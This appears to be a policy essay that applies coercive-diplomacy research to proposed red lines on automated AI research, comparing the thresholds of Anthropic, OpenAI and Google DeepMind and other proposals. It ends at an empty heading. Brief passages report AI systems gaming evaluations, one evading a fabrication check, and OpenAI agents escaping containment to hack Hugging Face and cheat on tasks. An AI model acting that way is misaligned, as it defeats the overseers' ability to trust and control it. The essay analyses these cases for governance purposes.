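# Designing Credible Red Lines for Automated AI Research: Evidence from Coercive Diplomacy

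## What a red line is and what automated AI research means

A red line is a declared limit on another party's conduct, with a threatened response if that party crosses it. States draw red lines in disputes over territory and weapons, and political scientists have spent decades studying why some hold and others fail. Governments, campaigners and AI companies have proposed similar limits on automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI systems. How far the political scientists' findings apply to these limits depends on what a red line consists of and what happens inside an AI laboratory.

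### The parts of a red line

Seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis became public, President Kennedy told Americans in *Statement on Cuba* (1962) that the Soviet Union was supplying Cuba with antiaircraft missiles, torpedo boats and some 3,500 technicians. He added that there was no evidence of Soviet bases or offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but said that if this changed, "the gravest issues would arise." The missiles arrived anyway, and American reconnaissance flights photographed the launch sites. In a radio and television address on 22 October, Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of deliberately defying his public warnings of 4 and 13 September.

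Kennedy was the declarer, and the Soviet leadership was the target. The trigger, meaning the observable condition that counts as crossing the line, was the appearance of anything on a short list that included a Soviet-bloc combat force, a Soviet base and offensive missiles. The threatened response was vague, since "gravest issues" could cover anything from a diplomatic protest to an invasion. A red line also needs an assurance, the promise that a target who complies will not suffer anyway. Kennedy left his assurance unspoken. He described the antiaircraft missiles and torpedo boats without attaching a threat to them, which let Moscow infer that such weapons would not bring on a crisis.

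People who declare red lines tend to neglect the assurance that they won't carry out the threat if the other side complies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The Cuban missile crisis raised the same difficulty. Schelling observed that once the missiles were gone, Washington might have decided it also wanted the antiaircraft batteries removed before it lifted its blockade.

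Some writers instead use "red line" to mean the point at which a government would actually lose patience, whether or not it has said so. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, calls the phrase a bad metaphor because it implies defined limits to what a state will accept. That criticism is fair when outsiders are guessing at hidden limits, but a declared line at least has a text that people can read and debate, even though the declarer's willingness to act on it can still change.

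### Deterrence, compellence and coercive diplomacy

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence, a word Schelling coined, uses one to make someone act, stop or undo something already done. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the declarer can set it up and then wait. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the declarer usually has to start doing something damaging and keep it up until the target gives way.

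Giving way is also more humiliating under compellence than under deterrence. Schelling noted that Soviet leaders could claim they had never intended to take Western Europe, and nobody could be sure what had held them back, but they could hardly claim they had been about to remove their missiles from Cuba anyway. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, cites a review of five empirical studies that put the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent.

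Coercive diplomacy is a narrower term. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, use it for threats meant to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse something already begun. They limit it to defensive aims and call offensive threats, which are meant to extract something, blackmail. Alexander George, who wrote the book's definitions, avoided the word "compellence" because it doesn't separate defensive from offensive threats and because it suggests that threats alone are enough, when a settlement may also need persuasion and concessions. Biddle uses the term more loosely, to mean compellence in peacetime.

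Most red lines are meant to deter conduct that has not happened yet, so the declarer can wait and the target can comply without seeming to. If deterrence fails, the declarer faces a problem of compellence, which means getting the target to stop or undo what it has done. Kennedy faced this problem in October 1962, when Soviet missiles were already in Cuba and Washington had to make the next move. Schelling admired the naval quarantine because it returned that decision to the Soviets. Once American ships were in position, Soviet captains and their superiors had to decide whether to sail on.

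Limits on automated AI research fall between deterrence and compellence, because the research is already going on. George lists "drawing a line" as a separate strategy for a defender who wants to rule out further steps after an opponent has started to change the situation. Schelling notes that deterring someone from continuing an activity has some of the character of compellence, because the target must change its behavior.

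### How AI systems do AI research

Building a better AI model is a cycle. Someone proposes an idea, such as a new way of selecting training data, and writes the code to try it. They run the experiment, usually on a small scale, and judge whether the improvement is real. Changes that work go into the training of the next model. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), a Chinese technology writer who uses the pen name 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) compared several projects in which AI systems improve AI systems and found that they all share much the same basic structure. The projects differ in where they store the gains from each round: in training data, in the model's internal weights, in the code of an AI agent, or in the infrastructure that trains the next model.

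AI systems now do much of the middle of this cycle. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), dated 30 November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, report that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude matches or beats skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment. Writing code is one step of the cycle, so an eightfold rise in code volume need not mean eightfold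 faster research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated research "intern", and its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Judging results is harder to hand over to AI, because a system that optimizes for a score sometimes finds ways to raise it without doing better work. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes experiments where this happened. At the startup Weco, one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, but the same system also produced speed-ups that turned out to be false. Another self-modifying program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, found a way around the check meant to catch its fabrications. People therefore keep control of the goals, the tests and the budget.

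### Recursive self-improvement and the case for a limit

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. People now use the term in at least two ways. AISI uses it for the full automation of AI research, and Favaro and Clark use it for a system that autonomously develops its own successor, adding "We are not there yet." 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 uses it more broadly, for any loop in which the gains from one round make the system better at improving itself in the next. Small loops of that kind already run inside bounded projects. If a declarer banned "recursive self-improvement" without specifying which meaning applied, it would be unclear whether current practice had already crossed the line.

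Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that whether such a loop would keep accelerating depends largely on the returns to software research. Suppose the stock of hardware stays fixed, and let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Once AI systems do the research, better software also means more research effort. Each doubling in efficiency then takes less time than the last if *r* is above one, and more time if it is below one. Eth and Davidson also consider two factors that could slow progress. Discovering better algorithms may require growing computing power, and every new system takes time to train.

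Governments worry partly about speed. AISI warns that faster progress would hasten capabilities useful for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and build safeguards. Governments also worry about control, because the more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts that incident among the reasons the heads of the leading American AI companies called in September for a slowdown. That month, the newsletter Turing Post reported that OpenAI did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

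It is still uncertain how quickly AI will take over AI research. AISI sees reasons why progress could either slow down or speed up, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on an expert workshop, reports disagreement about how far the automation could go. A limit set now would guard against something that may not happen, which affects how much anyone will give up to enforce it.

### Observable, credible, enforceable

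A workable red line has to be observable, meaning both sides can tell whether the target has crossed it. Two of Schelling's examples, overflights by spy planes and fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, are discrete acts that either happen or do not. Another, support for insurgents, is complex, poorly defined and hard to trace to anyone, so even the demand to stop it "at all" is ambiguous.

A red line also has to be credible, meaning the target expects the response. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line. Schelling thought part of Kennedy's September warning had been unclear or lacked credibility, because nothing about it made the response automatic.

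A red line must also be enforceable, meaning that the declarer can carry out the response and bear the consequences. A red line can be credible or enforceable without being both. A target may believe a bluff that the declarer could never bear to carry out, or doubt a threat that the declarer is able and willing to carry out. The consequences of Kennedy's quarantine were easier to bear than those of the alternatives, an air strike or invasion.

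### What the evidence can show

Archival case studies reconstruct a crisis from government records. George and Simons's volume covers seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy, from the pressure on Japan in 1941, which backfired, to the confrontation with Iraq in 1990 and 1991. Such studies can show how leaders interpreted a threat and why they gave in or held out, but not how often threats work. The volume is also limited to threats made by the United States. George acknowledged that the theory identifies what matters but does not allow reliable predictions about a particular crisis.

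Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a gray area, in this case an awkwardly placed island or an ambiguous stretch of border. States also gained territory far more often by fait accompli (taking it and leaving the other side to accept the loss or escalate) than by threatening until the other side handed it over. These counts are good evidence of how challengers behave but much weaker evidence of how many challenges red lines prevent, because the dataset can't include land grabs that never happened. UCSD's *Outline of Lecture 8*, a handout from a course on the strategic use of force, likewise notes that it is hard to know whether deterrence caused a success, and easier with compellence.

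Survey experiments test causes more directly. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, such as one in which a president makes a threat and backs down and another in which the president stays out, and compare how the groups rate the president. Because the groups are chosen at random, differences in their ratings can be attributed to the differences between the stories. But the respondents are usually members of the public, and their disapproval is at most one factor in what a foreign leader expects.

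### Where the AI case differs

All of that evidence concerns states. The parts of a red line carry over to automated AI research, but different things fill them.

| Part | Cuba, 1962 | A limit on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Declarer | The United States government | A government, several governments, or an AI company |
| Target | The Soviet government | A company, a foreign state, or the declarer itself |
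| Trigger | Offensive missiles, visible from the air | A step in a research process, or a jump in what a model can do |
| Threatened response | Unspecified at first, then a naval quarantine | Legal penalties, loss of computing power, or a self-imposed pause |
| Assurance | Implied tolerance of defensive arms; later, a promise to leave Castro alone | Freedom to work below the line, and rivals who stop there too |

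A company can be an easier target than a state, because a government can order a company under its own courts to stop instead of having to persuade it. A foreign company is backed by another government, so stopping it again requires diplomacy. Stopping even a domestic company may be expensive. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a government that halted the work would hurt its own economy. People within a company may also disagree about whether to stop. Schelling warned that the people in a government who are most sensitive to a threat may not be the ones in charge, and the same is true of a firm whose researchers want to slow down but whose investors do not.

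When a company sets a limit for itself, it has to impose the response on itself if it crosses that limit, a conflict Kennedy did not face. Martin describes the companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. A self-imposed line therefore needs an outside party, perhaps a regulator or a rival, that can penalize the company for abandoning it. Schelling's point that a state's commitment is worth little if the state can cancel it by announcement applies even more strongly to a company's limits on itself.

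A red line on automated AI research would forbid a process that takes place inside a building. The closest precedent is probably nuclear. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, study limits on nuclear capabilities, such as enriching uranium or testing a bomb, and ask how a state can exploit each limit's weaknesses to advance its program. It is even harder to say what counts as automated AI research, because the same chips and engineers also do ordinary product work and the share of research done by AI systems rises gradually.

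Automated AI research may also be harder to reverse than the deployment of missiles in Cuba, which the Soviet Union ended by shipping them home. Schelling observed that when the act to be deterred happens once and for all, a failure of deterrence is final. A company can delete a trained model, but its researchers will still know how they made it.

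## The limits on automated AI research proposed so far

The most detailed limits on automated AI research come from the companies that do it. Each company wrote its own limits and applies them only to itself. Scientists, campaigners and some of the companies' employees have asked for limits that would cover everyone. Governments have mostly let the companies decide what the limits should be.

### Anthropic's threshold

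At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable." Their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, triggers defined by what an AI system can do or has caused. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) cites a 2025 count of twelve published company policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

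Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives an unusually long definition of automated AI research. The company meets the definition if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation.

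To find such an acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate. It uses two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it saw without that help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, even greater acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

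Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a company that, in a normal year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so that its effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, and its effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

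Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated how large the difference is. Capabilities also depend on computing power for training, and AI is not speeding up its growth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore estimates that software improvements must arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers must now work ten times as fast to double its progress, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. If that is roughly right, Anthropic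 has drawn its line well past the point at which automation transforms a laboratory.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would also not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were keeping it far above where it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, with other factors slowing progress as fast as AI sped it up. The company wants to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A laboratory could therefore hand most of its research to AI and stay under the threshold if its pace of progress stayed level and it still needed some of its researchers.

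Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier, lower threshold from 2025, at which AI could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the entry-level threshold does not appear in version 3.4. The rewrite had other motives, but it raised the threshold just as models were approaching the old one.

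### What Anthropic has promised to do

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to more safety work. The company plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of its models' behavior. It also intends to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious conduct by people or AI systems.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer past this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should be able to make an equally convincing case that neither its own insiders, up to the chief executive, nor the goals its models acquired in training could cause one. Anthropic treats these recommendations as aspirations and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

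An appendix to the policy makes Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, but has not yet matched them itself.

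Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in this situation, which is arguably the most likely one. Its previous policy, which it replaced in February, was stricter and committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards," whatever other companies did.

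### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement, which it calls Critical, is further off. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model would reach this threshold if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it caused a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024. The faster pace would have to last for several months. If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

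A halt is a stronger response than anything Anthropic has promised unconditionally, but OpenAI is less likely to have to carry it out. OpenAI's threshold is progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or five times the pace. The companies measure progress differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an acceleration large enough to cross Anthropic's line could still fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also requires the pace to be sustained, which adds to the delay. Three months at that pace would bring fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could declare that the threshold had been crossed.

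Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a threshold for models whose use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." The threshold includes no number and doesn't define how much acceleration is substantial or which years the historical rates cover, so two honest people could disagree about whether a given year of research met it. If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind's main responses are tighter security for the model and a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company.

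Google DeepMind and OpenAI, like Anthropic, take account of what other developers do. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." OpenAI considers marginal risk, the risk it would add to what other developers already impose. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a threshold has been crossed.

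Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, measured the same way at every company, with each company free to set a stricter one. They think this is feasible for automated AI research, because a single minimum based on the rate of progress can cover the wording of all three companies. A common threshold for cyberattacks is harder to set, partly because Anthropic no longer has a cyberattack threshold. It put off defining one in 2025 and dropped the category in the 2026 rewrite.

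### Anthropic declares its threshold met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared, in the paperwork for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three successive versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

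The day before that filing, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy lets Anthropic act on expectations, which is sensible when benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. Relying on expectations also makes the declaration hard to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

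Some outside evidence exists for the months before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR used the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. An estimate this close to two could fall on either side of the threshold with a small change in method.

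METR also spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and says METR credited much of the gain to AI. Cotra, who did not work on the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Other readers are poorly placed to judge, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

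A declared crossing should trigger the response, but Anthropic wrote in its filing only that it was "evaluating the implications." Under the policy, Anthropic must have an outside party review a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its November determination on future models and its overall pace, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts. On a literal reading, the company could have crossed its line without yet having to get a review. The promises to delay are broader because they also apply to highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop.

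Later in November, the Swedish news site Techkoll summarized a *Financial Times* report in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy and that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, was criticizing the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, explaining that safety and security measures needed to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause in releases does not by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, which is the activity the threshold is about.

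In a roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast development proceeds (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### Scientists, campaigners and employees

Scientists had proposed a broader limit two years earlier. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing listing several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ..." The signatories counted creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability as copying.

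This line would bind every developer, and its trigger doesn't depend on a baseline rate. Its weakness is the word "approval." People still direct the work at the leading laboratories, so even heavily automated research arguably has human approval and assistance. A company could comply with the wording by having someone approve a batch of experiments that nobody had read closely. It is also unclear whether a system would cross the line if it were "able" to improve itself but its developer prevented it from doing so.

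The Beijing signatories gave more thought to enforcement than many later campaigners have. They wanted governments to register large training runs, and a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its domestic rules met common standards, as verified by international audit. Loss of market access is a real threat, aimed at governments as well as companies. The signatories had no power to impose it, so they were proposing a red line for states to declare.

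The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement "by the end of 2026." Its signatories want red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms," but they leave governments to negotiate what those lines and mechanisms should be. This probably helped them gather support, since people who disagree about where a line belongs can still agree that there should be one. But it also means negotiators have to make the hardest decisions in little time.

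Staff at AI companies have addressed automated research more directly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The emphasis on tools is sensible, because a red line is of little use to a government that cannot measure or slow the research. On 24 September, a civil society statement from AI Safety Connect addressed recursive self-improvement, a term that any limit would first have to define.

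### Governments

Heads of state joined the appeals in September 2026 with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Such a call can create political pressure, but it does not bind companies until a legislature or regulator turns it into a rule.

Existing rules rely heavily on the companies' own frameworks. Anterola and colleagues note that new legislation, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly requires companies to have them. In SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, legislators also set their own numerical thresholds for harm. The laws require companies to mitigate risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A company could double the speed of its research without causing any such harm, and people worry that by the time harm appeared, automated AI research would be far ahead of anyone's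 ability to control it.

A legal duty to have a framework makes a company's promise more serious, especially where the law attaches penalties. But the company still chooses what triggers its own restrictions, as if the United States had let the Soviet Union define which missiles in Cuba counted as offensive.

Some company leaders now want governments to go further. Chan and Huamani report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

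### The case against fixed limits

Anthropic makes a serious argument against stopping alone, which it used to justify loosening its policy in February. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. The argument is self-serving, since any company could use it to excuse almost anything, but that does not make it wrong. It applies to unilateral limits and, if anything, supports a limit that binds every developer at once.

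Fixed rules also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that teams were running frequent evaluations at the expense of better ones. It later stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or raise false alarms. The 2026 rewrite replaced lists of required controls for future models with a requirement for convincing arguments about safety. Some of this flexibility is useful in a field where a test can become obsolete within months. But it also gives a target more room to argue that it has not crossed the line, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

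A related objection is that a simple ceiling does not account for how a company builds its systems. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. On that view, a company with excellent security and close monitoring might safely automate research that would be reckless at a less careful company, but a limit on speed alone would apply equally to both.

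Critics also fear that fixed limits would entrench the leading laboratories. If governments forbade every company to let automation double its rate of progress, the leaders would keep the models, chips and customers they already have, while a smaller company that hoped to catch up by automating its research would have to stay behind. Limits based on the rate of progress are particularly prone to this problem, because a company that starts behind has to move faster than the leaders to overtake them, and may reach the limit while its models are still weaker than theirs. Compliance costs also favor large companies, which can afford comprehensive logging and security against hostile states far more easily than startups can.

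This concern is a good reason to choose the trigger carefully. A limit that applied only above some absolute level of capability would apply to the leading companies first and exempt most small ones, which fits Anthropic's own recommendation to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But it would also let followers close the gap while the leaders waited, so the leaders would have the strongest reason to resist the limit or to insist that it cover their nearest rivals too. Without a common rule, however, a company that adopts weak or unverifiable triggers puts pressure on the others to match it, which Anterola and colleagues describe as a race to the bottom.

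### Five proposals compared

The table compares five of the proposals. A dash marks a part that the proposers left for others to fill in.

| Declarer | Target | Trigger | Response | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Itself | Progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly through automation, or models that can replace its research staff | More security, logging and testing; delay only under certain conditions about competitors | Itself, with outside review of some risk reports |
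| OpenAI | Itself | A generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months, or a superhuman research agent | Halt to development until it has specified safeguards | Itself |
| Google DeepMind | Itself | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Tighter security; safety review before large-scale internal use | Itself |
| Scientists in Beijing, 2024 | All developers | A system able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Restricted market access for countries with inadequate rules | An international audit, by a body yet to be created |
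| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | All developers, through governments | — | — | — |

The Global Call has the most empty cells, as expected for a request to begin negotiations. Each company sets its own red lines, is the party they apply to, and judges whether it has crossed them, even though the companies' rows look complete. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to independent verification, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

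The table has no column for assurance because the five proposals offer little of it. Under all of them, a developer that stops at the line has no guarantee that the others will stop there too. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures is a partial exception, since it commits Anthropic not to exploit a rival's caution.

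## Choosing where to draw the line

The proposed red lines range from a rate of progress to an AI system that improves itself without human approval. The choice matters because a target that wants to keep advancing will usually look for a way around the line before it considers openly defying it. Dan Altman, the political scientist who collected the data on land grabs, built a theory of crises on that observation.

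### How targets get around a line

Political scientists have usually treated a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it would fight rather than give way. Altman instead describes a challenger that tries to take as much as it can without a war, and a defender that sets red lines to prevent this. The challenger looks for a gain that the line doesn't clearly forbid, takes it, and leaves the defender to decide whether the loss is worth a fight. It can do this without finding out how determined the defender is.

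*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares a fait accompli to an armed robber grabbing a wealthy man's wallet and betting that the man won't attack him to get it back. Unlike a threat, the grab can work even if the man doubts the robber would fire.

A line is easier to get around if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes the point where it falls from the points on either side. A target can go slightly over such a line, and whoever drew it then struggles to justify a heavy response to a small excess. In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, though nothing special happens to uranium at that level. Pakistan went past it within a few years, and American aid continued until 1990.

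An imprecise line leaves doubt about which acts it covers. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in November 1968 what the word meant, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced. On that reading, Israel could build a bomb without breaking its promise.

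Incomplete lines are clear about what they forbid but leave open another way to the same end. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin but left the air corridors open. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Soviet forces could have stopped the flights only by shooting down unarmed planes.

If a line is unverifiable, the declarer cannot tell, or cannot show others, that the target has crossed it. Kennedy's September 1962 warning covered Soviet combat troops in Cuba as well as missiles. The Soviet Union sent about 41,000 troops, but American intelligence counted far fewer. Reconnaissance planes could photograph a launch site much more easily than count soldiers.

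### Land grabs since 1918

Altman's evidence comes from a century of territorial disputes. He classified attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force, territory handed over under threat as coercion, and attempts to seize a small part of a state as faits accomplis. Maass, in *Salami Tactics*, cites his finding that states since the First World War have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threat. Islands are an especially tempting target. Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918. Only one, in the Falklands, led to war, and no third party fired a shot to defend any of the victims.

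The best-known figure, that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a gray area, is hard to interpret without knowing how much disputed territory is gray to begin with. If neighbors mostly quarrel over stray islands and badly drawn borders, a challenger choosing at random would often pick a gray area. Altman's other finding, that land grabs in gray areas were less likely to provoke a war, is stronger evidence because it compares them with other land grabs.

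The theory also assumes that the challenger is reluctant to be seen crossing the line. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that neither India nor Pakistan has hesitated to use force when it had the chance, so the theory explains their crises poorly. A company that answers to its own country's courts has much more reason to stay technically within the rules than either government did. The theory probably fits domestic limits on AI companies well, but limits on a rival state less well.

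A declarer who words the line more clearly fixes only its imprecision, which may be why Altman warns that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea" against faits accomplis.

### Salami tactics

A target can also cross a line so gradually that no single step seems worth a response. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted in the 1940s of having cut away his rivals "like slices of salami." Schelling illustrated the method with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades deeper, and is soon swimming.

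In Maass's model of salami tactics, the challenger decides whether to take something, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. In a simplified version, let *v* be what the rival has just lost, *f* the further losses it expects if it gives in, *p* the chance that retaliation would reverse the loss, and *c* the harm the rival would suffer by retaliating. The rival should retaliate only if *p*(*v* + *f*) is greater than *c*. Taking a little at a time keeps *v* small, and seeming to have modest aims keeps *f* small.

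Maass derives five conditions that make the tactic attractive:

- Retaliation would cost the rival a great deal.
- The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the gain.
- Each step is cheap for the challenger.
- The rival has little fear of further steps.
- The challenger expects the first gain to open the way to others.

He illustrates them with the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. In Florida, the United States let sympathetic private citizens seize some of the territory. American settlers in part of Spanish West Florida rebelled in 1810, and President Madison then annexed the land they had taken.

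Most of these conditions apply to an AI laboratory that hands its research to AI one task at a time. Each step is an ordinary engineering decision that is worthwhile on its own and makes the next step easier. Stopping a leading company would be expensive, and its staff would still know what they had learned. The condition most open to argument is the rival's fear of further steps, because people disagree about whether automated research leads to runaway progress. A regulator who doubts that it does will see each step as only a small loss. The laboratory can also pass a limit without planning to, just by taking one useful step after another.

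Two cases chosen to illustrate a model can't show how common the tactic is. Altman's records contain only a few instances since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took small pieces of territory from another. The tactic may well be more common with technology, which tends to advance in small steps anyway.

Maass recommends leaving the decision to escalate with the aggressor, so that the defender doesn't have to start a fight. Maass (2025) extends this to international law, which has relatively clear red lines against armed force but not against lesser aggression. He wants legal responses to work by denial, which means stopping aggressors from getting what they want. For automated AI research, this favors requiring a company to get permission before it takes a step, rather than letting a regulator object afterward.

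### Where to stop a nuclear program

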